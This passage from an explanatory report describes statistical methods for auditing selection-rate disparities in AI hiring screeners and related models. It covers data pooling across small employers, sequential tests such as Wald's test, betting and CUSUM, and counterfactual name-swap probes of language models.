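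The National Center for Health Statistics' *eMKF* (2024) describes a later version of the method that can handle curved trends and unevenly spaced years. The agency developed it because the usual alternatives were to merge several years of data, which makes the estimates out of date, or to combine Asian people with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, which can hide differences between them.

Rural healthcare providers have the same problem as small employers, because a rural hospital may treat too few patients with a given condition for anyone to judge its care. Medicare's administrators asked the National Quality Forum, a US organisation that endorses measures of healthcare quality, to find a solution. The report from its panel of five experts, *Addressing Low Case-Volume in Healthcare Performance Measurement of Rural Providers* (2019), recommended "borrowing strength" from a provider's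 past performance, similar providers and related measures, and letting the data determine how much weight each source gets. A hospital with plenty of recent patients would borrow little or nothing.

The panel accepted that patient volume could sometimes help set the value toward which a model pulls its estimates, as in the revised model of hospital death rates. But it thought analysts might overuse patient volume because it is easy to obtain. High volume may improve care through practice, or good care may attract more patients. Which causes which hardly matters for prediction alone, but it matters more if the estimate affects payments, because a good small hospital could lose money for being small.

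They also recommended reporting the probability that a provider is above or below a given standard, which they considered easier to use than a confidence interval. For the employer, the probability that the gap exceeds 5 points is about 70% if true gaps vary between employers by 5 points, and 84% if they vary by 12.

There is little direct evidence on how well this advice works for rural providers. The panel called for simulation studies, but the follow-up report, the National Quality Forum's *Rural-Relevant Quality Measures for Testing of Statistical Approaches to Address Low Case-Volume* (2020), only selected 15 measures for future testing. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups* supports part of the advice. It found that several years of consistently poor results identified low-quality practices that a single year could not reliably identify, while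 consistency across different measures was less useful. An employer might similarly learn more from a screener's past selection rates than from another measure, such as the tone of its rejection letters.

### Who can bring the records together

Usually only the vendor has records from every deployment. It can also run the same cases through each client's version of a model. Pymetrics did this at the request of Bommasani and colleagues, evaluating a sample of applicants with 495 of its models and getting usable results for 939 people. When every model scores the same applicants, differences in selection rates can't come from who applied. An evaluator could use such a test to decide which deployments are similar enough to pool.

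Clients can benefit from each other's records without seeing them. The National Quality Forum's panel suggested publishing the weights and the values toward which estimates are pulled, so that providers could calculate their own scores. A screening vendor could likewise publish the average gap and the standard deviation of true gaps across employers. With those two numbers, a small employer could do the calculation in the table at the start of this section.

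SureMap needs only each group's average result and number of cases, plus an estimate of the variance. Sharing these summaries is safer than sharing applications, but they can still reveal individual outcomes. If an employer reports one applicant from a small group and a selection rate of 0%, anyone who knows who applied learns that the screener rejected that person. Withholding small counts protects applicants but excludes the groups that most need pooling. Khodak and colleagues leave methods that protect clients' privacy to future work.

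Vendors may also have little reason to look for disparities. Researchers at pymetrics had published an analysis of overall selection rates that found nothing to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bana told Dunham that legal exposure lies with the employer, not the vendor, although Dunham also reports that a judge has allowed a lawsuit to treat the software company Workday as an employer. If Bana is right, vendors have less legal incentive than employers to search for disparities, even though they hold more data. Bommasani and colleagues secured terms that prevented pymetrics from editing or vetoing their research. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

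Even a willing vendor may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Clients decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. If applicants who leave out their race fare differently from those who state it, adding more employers will not remove the bias caused by the missing data.

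## Can a disparity be detected by watching cases as they arrive?

The methods described so far analyse a finished batch of records. The employer could instead check its records each time the screener handles another applicant, and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This would protect people who apply later in the year, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

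Checking the records repeatedly as cases arrive raises the risk of a false alarm, just as checking many subgroups does. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk rises with the number of evenly spaced checks, and how strict each check must be to keep the overall risk at 5%.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm at the 0.05 level | Level that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
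|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |
| No limit | 100% | None |

Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. Because five checks were planned, the result at any check needed a p-value below 0.0158 to count as significant. At the last check, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients in one group and 53% in the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. This difference would have been significant in a single test, but Pocock considered it interesting and inconclusive.

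The employer could use the same correction to check its records once a year for five years. Its chance of detecting a true 15-point gap in the first year would fall from 41% to 24%, but by the fifth year it would be above 95%. However, the employer must decide the number of checks in advance and keep to it. Pocock's survey of cancer trials received answers about stopping rules for 38 trials, and 22 of them had none.

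### Wald's test

Sequential tests avoid this restriction. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard test required a fixed number of rounds, such as 1,000. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reports that a captain objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. Friedman and Allen Wallis, then government statisticians, couldn't solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presents a method for deciding after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or collect more data.

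The method uses a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose the employer knows from long experience that the screener advances 40% of group A, and wants to know whether it advances 40% or 25% of group B. Each group B rejection multiplies the ratio by 0.75 / 0.60, or 1.25, and each advancement multiplies it by 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.625. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the employer would declare a disparity if the ratio reached 16 and declare none if it fell to 0.21. After 30 rejections and 10 advancements the ratio is about 7.3, so the employer would keep collecting cases.

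If group B's true rate is 25%, this test needs about 40 group B applicants on average, while a fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs 61. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But the employer must specify both possible rates for group B in advance and seldom knows group A's rate exactly.

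### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that doesn't require the evaluator to specify any rates. It works like a gambling game in which a sceptic bets that the model favours one group:

1. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of results, one from each group, the sceptic chooses a stake λ.
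3. The evaluator scores an advancement as 1 and a rejection as 0, and subtracts group B's score from group A's.
4. The evaluator multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1 + λ × the difference.
5. If wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the evaluator declares a disparity. For a 5% rate, this threshold is 20.

With a stake of one third, wealth rises by a third when only the group A applicant advances and falls by a third when only the group B applicant does. If both advance or neither does, it stays the same.

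If the screener advances both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so average wealth stays at 1 however the sceptic bets. This remains true if the sceptic stops on reaching 20. Wealth can never be negative, so if the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, average wealth would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every pair and uses the results to decide when to stop.

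Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast this with a weaker guarantee that holds separately at each moment. A monitor with only the weaker guarantee will almost certainly make a mistake if it runs for long enough.

If the screener's true rates are 40% and 25%, only the group A applicant advances in 30% of pairs (0.40 × 0.75) and only the group B applicant in 15% (0.60 × 0.25). The best fixed stake is then one third, and the logarithm of wealth grows on average by:

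0.30 × ln(4/3) + 0.15 × ln(2/3) = 0.0255 per pair

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching the threshold takes about 118 pairs. At 40 group B applicants a year, that is about three years. After one typical year, with 12 gains and 6 losses, wealth would be only about 2.8.

A stake that is too large can do more harm than one that is too small. With a stake of one half, detection would take about 170 pairs, and with two thirds, wealth would typically shrink despite the real disparity. The best stake depends on the unknown gap, so Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each pair, keeping it between −1/2 and 1/2. A negative stake is a bet that the model favours group B. Because the stake takes time to learn, detection will probably take more than 118 pairs.

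Pairing applicants one to one also discards 120 of the 160 group A applicants each year. Chugg and colleagues instead average the group A results that have accumulated since the last bet. If four group A applicants arrive for each one from group B, averaging reduces the expected wait from 118 group B applicants to about 75, or just under two years.

The table gives the chance of detecting the employer's 15-point gap by the end of each year, rounded to the nearest 5%. The betting columns assume the best fixed stake, so their figures are optimistic. The last column is for an employer that runs a single z-test on all its records at the end of that year, without looking at them earlier.

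| Year | Betting on single pairs | Betting with averaged group A results | One planned z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Being able to stop at any time therefore reduces power somewhat. If an employer is willing to check only once a year, Pocock's correction would do nearly as well as the averaged bets, and the employer would not need to know the best stake.

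Chugg and colleagues also let an evaluator who has run out of data draw a random number between 0 and 1 and declare a disparity if wealth is at least 20 times that number. An evaluator with a wealth of 2.8 would have a 14% chance of declaring one. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but an employer would struggle to justify an accusation of bias that depended on a random draw.

### Experiments and unequal sampling

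Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to find how large a gap chance would produce. They used models trained on loan and US census data, with gaps in true positive rates of 3.4 and 9 points. Repeating the permutation test after each batch of cases without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level for every new batch fixed this but delayed detection. The betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit and almost always detected the gap fastest at a given false-alarm rate. Pocock's correction would have made the permutation test harder to beat, because it is less severe than repeated halving.

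The time to detection still depends heavily on the size of the gap. The paper's upper bound on the average time is proportional to:

(1 / gap²) × log(1 / (gap² × α))

Halving the gap therefore makes the bound more than four times as long, much as it does for the fixed sample sizes calculated earlier.

The method can also use records that over-represent some groups. The evaluator weights each case by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. If technical applicants' share of an employer's records is twice their share of the population, each of them counts as half a case. Large weights could make wealth negative, so the sceptic has to bet less, which slows detection.

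In one experiment, a model predicted a higher average risk of non-repayment for men than for women in a synthetic health-insurance dataset. The researchers drew up to 70% of the cases from a single US region. The betting test took longer to detect the difference than it did with a representative sample, but it was still faster than permutation tests run on a representative sample. Weighting the cases to correct for skewed sampling requires known sampling probabilities, or at least limits on how wrong the estimated weights could be, and an employer whose records consist of complaints usually has neither.

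### Testing against a tolerance

Chugg and colleagues also allow a tolerance. They split the sceptic's wealth between two games, one for each direction of disparity, and subtract the tolerance from each result. If the employer tolerated gaps of up to 5 points, detecting a true 15-point gap with single pairs would take about 320 pairs, or eight years.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, proposed a test that can also declare a model compliant. It is meant for outside auditors, who can submit cases to a model but can't inspect how it works. After each case, the auditor calculates:

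Λ = log(L₁ / L₀)

- L₁ is the highest probability of the observed results under any pair of rates that differ by more than the tolerance.
- L₀ is the highest probability under any pair of rates within the tolerance.

The auditor declares a violation if Λ reaches 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. For the employer's 200 applicants and a tolerance of 5 points, the best-fitting rates outside the tolerance are the observed 40% and 25%, and those within it are about 38% and 33%. Λ is 0.74, so the result is inconclusive. The same selection rates would have to continue for nearly four years before the auditor could declare a violation.

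The two thresholds are the logarithms of 16 and 0.21, the limits in Wald's test. Wald's test fixes both hypotheses in advance, but this one picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the data, so the proof that Wald's test has limited error rates doesn't apply. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call the thresholds operational and don't claim that they guarantee particular error rates. If an auditor needs a proven limit on false alarms, the betting version is safer.

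The experiments tested the method on models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and compared results for men and women. Each audit could use up to 4,000 cases and was repeated 20 times. The table gives the average number of cases each audit used for gaps in positive predictions, with a tolerance of 5 points. A logit is the unbounded number that a model converts into a score between 0 and 1.

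| Data and model | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census, fully trained | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| California census, briefly trained | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult census, fully trained | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult census, briefly trained | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

At the employer's volume, collecting 191 real cases would take about a year, and collecting 2,349 would take almost 12 years. Even with thousands of cases available, 25–30% of the decision-only audits on the California data were inconclusive, because the true gaps were only about 4 points above the tolerance.

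Scores can provide more evidence than decisions because they show how close each case was to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. However, average scores can differ between groups even when selection rates are equal. Suppose a screener advances 40% of each group and gives every rejected applicant a score of 0.3. If successful applicants score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the average scores differ by 0.12. That difference could matter if recruiters rank applicants by score, but it doesn't violate a limit on the difference in selection rates.

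Richer outputs helped much less with true positive rates. On the California data, where the gaps were within the tolerance, audits that used decisions or scores usually declared compliance, while many that used logits were inconclusive. On the Adult data, the true gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 80% and 70% of the decision-only audits, respectively, were inconclusive. Neither scores nor logits consistently reduced the number of cases needed.

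Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that a fixed-sample test on the Adult data gave the right answer every time with 3,362 cases. But they had calculated the right answer from those same 3,362 cases, so the test had no sampling error. The sequential audits made few outright mistakes. When they used decisions alone, the only errors were two false findings of a violation in the 20 audits of one compliant model.

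### When the model changes before the evidence arrives

Sequential tests can stop early if the evidence is strong, but they can't make each case more informative. A small deployment may therefore have to wait years for a result, and the model could change in the meantime.

The betting test remains valid when selection rates drift, as long as the two groups' rates stay equal. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for the first 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test kept its false-alarm rate within the limit and detected the change sooner than the corrected permutation test, which sometimes exceeded its limit because it assumes stable conditions.

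An alarm shows only that a disparity existed at some time. Suppose the employer's screener has a 15-point gap for two typical years, which brings the sceptic's wealth to about 7.7. The vendor then replaces it with a fair model. Wealth could still reach the alarm threshold of 20 by chance, with a probability of up to 7.7 / 20, or 38%. The employer would then wrongly attribute the old model's disparity to the new one.

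A period of fair results can also delay detection of a later disparity. If a screener advances 40% of both groups for a year, a sceptic who keeps staking one third will typically lose about two thirds of their wealth. If an update then reduces group B's rate to 25%, recovering this loss delays detection by more than a year. The adjustable stake reduces this delay by staying small while the results show no gap.

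The employer could restart the test at a wealth of 1 after each update, but this discards the earlier evidence. If the vendor updates the screener every year, the employer would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a 15-point gap in any one version with single pairs, or 25% with averaged results. Each restart also adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm, so the risk of at least one false alarm over five fair versions could reach 23%.

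Ignoring updates isn't safe either. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predicted complications after 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. The models were trained on 2013 data and checked every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with and without updates designed to maintain overall accuracy. Gaps between groups changed over time in both cases. When gaps were already shifting, updates sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made them worse.

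Measures that depend on actual outcomes are delayed further when those outcomes are slow to arrive. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS risk scores from a Florida county in the order they were issued. A false positive could be confirmed only after a defendant had gone two years without reoffending, so the monitor could not produce a result until then. It then established unfairness in less than a month. If a vendor updated such a model every year, every result would apply to a version no longer in use.

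Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can determine a system's long-run fairness without assumptions about how the system changes. A model could behave one way for any length of time and then switch permanently to another, and the switch could not be predicted from the earlier record.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

An evaluator can detect disparities sooner by accepting more false alarms. For the employer's betting test with single pairs and the best fixed stake, the trade-off is:

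| Wealth needed for an alarm | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Pairs needed for a 15-point gap | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 20% | 63 | 1.6 |
| 10 | At most 10% | 90 | 2.3 |
| 20 | At most 5% | 118 | 2.9 |
| 100 | At most 1% | 181 | 4.5 |

If an alarm only prompts a recruiter to reread some applications, a threshold of 5 or 10 may be reasonable. A public accusation of discrimination should require much stronger evidence.

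For an evaluator who monitors k groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to k/α, which is 100 for five groups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies two other ways to combine evidence, which could also apply to several employers that use the same screener. One is to multiply the sceptics' wealth together. If it reaches 2.8 at each of three employers in a year, the product exceeds 20, the threshold for an alarm. But if only one of the three has a disparity, the wealth at the other two will typically fall to about 0.3 each, and the product will be below 1. The other way is to average the wealth, which protects against this but is much slower when the disparity is widespread. The paper also presents a test that balances the two methods. Its alarm would mean that at least one employer has a disparity, without identifying which.

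Many monitoring systems instead use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which is designed to detect changes:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − normal gap − allowance)

The system raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long period of fair behavior doesn't delay detection of a later disparity, though it can in a fixed-stake betting test.

Roy and colleagues tested this method in their simulated hospital audit. They compared patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, with commercially insured patients. They calculated the gap in batches of 1,200 patients and worsened it partway through each of 48 runs. The thresholds are multiples of the gap's normal standard deviation.

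| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 11 |

The strictest threshold reduced false alarms by about 80% but missed three more changes than the loosest. The delays leave out the missed changes, so they understate the disadvantage of a strict threshold.

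Whether a CUSUM monitor raises an alarm can depend more on how long a disparity lasts than on how high it peaks. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) monitored 21 combinations of models and datasets after a fairness correction and then simulated a decline. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps below the limit of 10 points. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of decline and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 1 point to about 13 but didn't stay high long enough to trigger an alarm.

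A threshold that works in one population may also fail in another. Roy and colleagues simulated three patient populations. At the middle threshold, one produced all 27 false alarms, and another had seven of the eight missed changes. They recommend setting the threshold with data from a stable period in the population where the model will be used. The employer couldn't realistically do this, because filling even one batch of 1,200 applicants would take six years.

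## How do counterfactual probes test a model without waiting for real cases?

All the methods described so far depend on real applicants, and the employer gets only 40 a year from group B. With a counterfactual probe, the evaluator doesn't have to wait for more. The evaluator gives the model two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the decisions. A recruiter would recognise the second version, but a model that keeps no memory between requests processes it as a new case. The evaluator can also put a group B name on a group A application, and so use all 200 of the employer's files to test how the screener treats group B.

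### From résumé experiments to model tests

Economists developed this design to study human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, recount its history. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively white names had received 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. Callbacks were rare, so the gap was only about 3 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Each data point in these experiments required an application to a real vacancy. Testing a model takes only two requests:

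1. Take files that the deployment has handled, along with its own prompt, settings and threshold.
2. Make two versions of each file that differ only in the group signal.
3. Submit the two versions as separate requests.
4. Count the reversals, meaning pairs in which only one version advances, separately for each direction.

The settings matter because many language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and evaluators often set it to zero to get steadier answers. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on audits of medical AI agents, warns that this tests a different system from the one in use. Suppose a group B name lowers an applicant's chance of advancing from 51% to 49%. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so the name would reverse the decision every time. If the deployed model samples its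 answers, the name would change the outcome for about one such applicant in 50.

The choice of names matters because a name can also suggest age or social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group, which helps separate the effect of the group from the effect of a particular name.

### The paired test

Suppose the employer runs all 200 files in both versions and gets these results:

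| | Group B version advances | Group B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A version advances** | 62 | 14 |
| **Group A version rejected** | 4 | 120 |

The screener advances 76 of the group A versions and 66 of the group B versions, a net effect of 10 files in 200, or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 182 pairs with matching decisions and looks only at the 18 reversals. If the name made no difference, each reversal would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test, also known as a sign test, asks how often 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

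p = 2 × (probability of 4 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 = 0.03

With many reversals, evaluators can use an approximation, where b and c are the numbers of reversals in each direction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it gives 4.5 and a p-value of 0.034.

If the same selection rates, 38% and 33%, came from two separate groups of 200 applicants, the p-value would be about 0.30. Separate groups also differ in qualifications, which adds noise that pairing removes. The net effect has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points in the paired test, compared with 4.8 for separate groups. To match that precision without pairing, the employer would need more than 1,000 applicants in each group.

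The number of files needed for 80% power depends on the net effect, g, and the share of pairs that reverse, d:

n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

The probe needs about 280 files to detect a 5-point effect if decisions reverse in 9% of pairs, while detecting a 5-point gap in selection rates takes 4,500 real applicants. The employer could reach 280 by adding files from the previous year.

However, the probe measures only the part of the gap in selection rates that comes from names. As submitted, 10 of the 40 group B applications advanced. Suppose 12 advance when they carry group A names. The name then accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points between the groups, and the other 10 come from something else in the files. Group B applicants might have less relevant experience, or the screener might react to clues that the evaluator left in place, such as a school or a club. A probe that finds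 no effect of names therefore doesn't rule out a disparity.

### Why ten runs of one file are not ten files

An evaluator can easily run every pair ten times, but the repeats should not be counted as separate cases. If the employer counted them that way and got the same pattern each time, it would record 140 reversals against group B and 40 in its favour. McNemar's test on those totals would give a p-value below one in a trillion, even though the evidence still came from 200 applications. Any application with an unusual feature that makes the screener react to names would count ten times. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. One of its remedies is to average the answers to each prompt before any analysis.

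The effective number of cases depends on how similar the repeated answers are:

effective number = N × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of files, R is the number of runs per file, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same file. If ρ is 0.8, running each of 200 files ten times produces 2,000 answers, which provide only as much information as about 244 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, applies this correction to its own results. Its 8,830 responses came from 350 recurring prompts and provided as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so its published confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

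Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repetition helps. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The variance of a model's average score is:

variance = (σ² + m / R) / N

- σ² is the variation between problems, which repetition can't reduce.
- m is the variation between runs of the same problem, which it can.

On average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Even running each problem an unlimited number of times would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The gain would probably be larger at a higher temperature, because answers would vary more between runs.

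Repeated runs are more useful if the employer only wants to know how the screener treats these 200 files. Variation between files is then not sampling error, and each extra run makes the answer more precise.

### Measuring random variation

A few repeats are also necessary because some decisions change even when the input doesn't. Suppose the employer submits 200 unchanged files twice and 8 decisions differ. Random variation could then explain roughly 8 of the 18 reversals in the probe. This variation doesn't bias the net effect, because random reversals are equally likely in either direction. But the employer would have to run an applicant's file many more times before telling any one of the 14 that they lost an interview because of their name.

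*Instability Floors* recommends reporting the reversal rate beside the reversal rate from repeated identical inputs, which it calls the floor. A reversal rate no higher than the floor is inconclusive. Estimating the floor requires a reasonable number of cases. In the paper's data, it was 13.6% when estimated from four medical cases and 8.7% from sixteen.

The net effect and the reversal rate can each show a problem that the other misses. For example, opposite effects in different jobs can cancel out in the net effect, as they can in merged records, but they would still raise the reversal rate above the floor.

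Models can also react to changes that have nothing to do with group membership. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), repeating an audit of multiple-choice answers with a different random seed changed only 0.5% of decisions, but reversing the order of the options changed 38–73% of them in some models. An evaluator should keep the layout of the two versions identical. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) adds a control that replaces random words of the same length in the same part of the text. If replacing random words changes the decision as often as replacing names does, the model is probably sensitive to any edit.

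### A probe of 14 models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues applied the résumé design to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. A second comparison used 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

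The table shows the net effects for five of the models.

| Model | Effect of race | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points in favour of Black names | 0.2 points in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.4 points in favour of Black names | Not significant |
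| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favoured white candidates. It gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. When the answers differed, it favoured the white candidate 953 times and the Black candidate 443 times. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black candidates, and seven of them still did after a Bonferroni correction. The largest effect was 3.0 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

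Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and think it is consistent with changes in how developers train models to behave. But their evidence about the earlier generation comes from a single model. The evidence that newer models differ from one another is clearer. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-3.1-8B, showed no significant racial effect. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, even from the same developer.

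The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated intervals by resampling whole job advertisements, and their conclusions didn't change. They could detect such small effects because they had so many pairs. By the formula above, detecting an effect like GPT-3.5-turbo's with 80% power would take about 1,000 pairs, so a test using the employer's 200 files would usually miss it.

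### A probe of emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on emergency triage. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's gender and first name within each pair. The models, run at temperature zero, rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale.

In the table, the net effect is the share of pairs in which the model rated the woman as less urgent minus the share in which it rated the man as less urgent. It is calculated from the reversal rates and ratios in the paper. The last column comes from a test in which Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral.

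| Model | Pairs rated differently | Net effect | Pairs rated differently with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 4.4 points against women | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.7 points against women | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 0.5 points against women (not significant) | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.5 points against men (not significant) | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 1.8 points against men | 63.5% |

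Nemotron's ratings differed in almost four times as many pairs as Gemini's, but the two models' net effects were about the same size, in opposite directions. Nemotron would have looked far more biased than Gemini if judged by reversal rate alone.

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, because all had reversal rates above the 5% limit they had set in advance for random variation. To check that limit, they submitted 500 cases to Gemini twice, and 2 of the 499 usable pairs of ratings differed (0.4%). They did not repeat this check with the other four models.

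The last column suggests that the limit was much too low for some of them. Removing the name, age and gender should make the two versions of a case identical, so this test in effect gives a model the same input twice. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still gave the two versions different ratings about as often as they did for the original pairs, or more often. Their reversal rates are therefore weak evidence that they are sensitive to gender, while Gemini's and GPT-4.1-Nano's are stronger evidence.

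The evidence against DeepSeek is that, in its reversals, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. This ratio fell to 1.00 when identity was removed. Among patients with chest pain, 91 reversals went against the woman and 10 against the man. A comparison between groups would have missed this, because among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same rating, the share later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 points between women and men.

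Young and Matthews then changed the name and the gender separately. With DeepSeek, changing only the stated gender and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57 against women. Changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, gave 1.02. The stated gender therefore seems to have an effect by itself, and a stronger one when the name matches.

When only the gender changed, Gemini's ratings didn't shift consistently in either direction. Its bias might appear only when name and gender change together, but the tests that changed each detail separately used a different online service from Gemini's main test. About 18–19% of ratings changed whichever detail was edited, so switching services may have caused some of the changes. Repeating 500 cases couldn't test for this because both runs used the second service. An evaluator should run both versions of every pair through the same service, preferably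 at the same time.

### Testing a system that ranks applicants

Many applicant-tracking systems rank candidates and pass a fixed number to a recruiter. In August 2026, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, described a method for testing such systems in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A language model first writes résumés with no signs of identity, some suited to the job and some not. It then adds details such as gender, age or disability without changing the qualifications. Including unsuitable candidates can expose a system that promotes unqualified people from a favoured group.

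The method counts how many candidates move into or out of the top ten, and applies McNemar's exact test if there are fewer than 25 such moves. In a demonstration with 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs, between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, depending on which details the model had added. Yashwant and colleagues counted any rate up to 5% as a pass.

This part of the method has a serious flaw because it gives every candidate the same new identity and ranks them only against each other. If the system deducted ten points from every woman, the ranking among 100 women would stay the same, and nobody would enter or leave the top ten. Even when the ranking does change, each candidate who leaves the top ten is replaced by another, so the numbers entering and leaving are always equal and McNemar's test can never find a difference between them. The method's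 separate comparison of average scores could still detect a uniform penalty.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by changing one candidate's name at a time and leaving the other 99 candidates unchanged. The result shows whether that candidate would have lost a place on the shortlist with a different name. If the system scores each application separately, this takes no extra queries, because the evaluator can compare each new score with the existing ones.

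### Choosing the most informative queries

An outside auditor may have a limited number of queries, for example because a vendor restricts access. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) began the theoretical study of how to audit with fewer queries than random sampling needs, by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

Suppose an auditor knows that a screener advances everyone with at least a certain number of months' experience, somewhere between 1 and 128. The auditor can ask about a candidate in the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat, finding the cut-off in seven queries. If the auditor also knows how experience is distributed in each group, they can then calculate both selection rates. Measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points with random queries would take hundreds of cases from each group.

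Yan and Zhang generalise this idea. Their auditor knows which family of models the screener belongs to and tracks every model in it that fits the answers so far. The audit ends when all of those models have nearly the same disparity. The method also protects against a company that passes an audit and then switches to another model in the family. If the new model would have given the same answers to the auditor's queries, its disparity must be close to the auditor's estimate. Random sampling doesn't give this protection, because the company could change its decisions on cases that the auditor never submitted.

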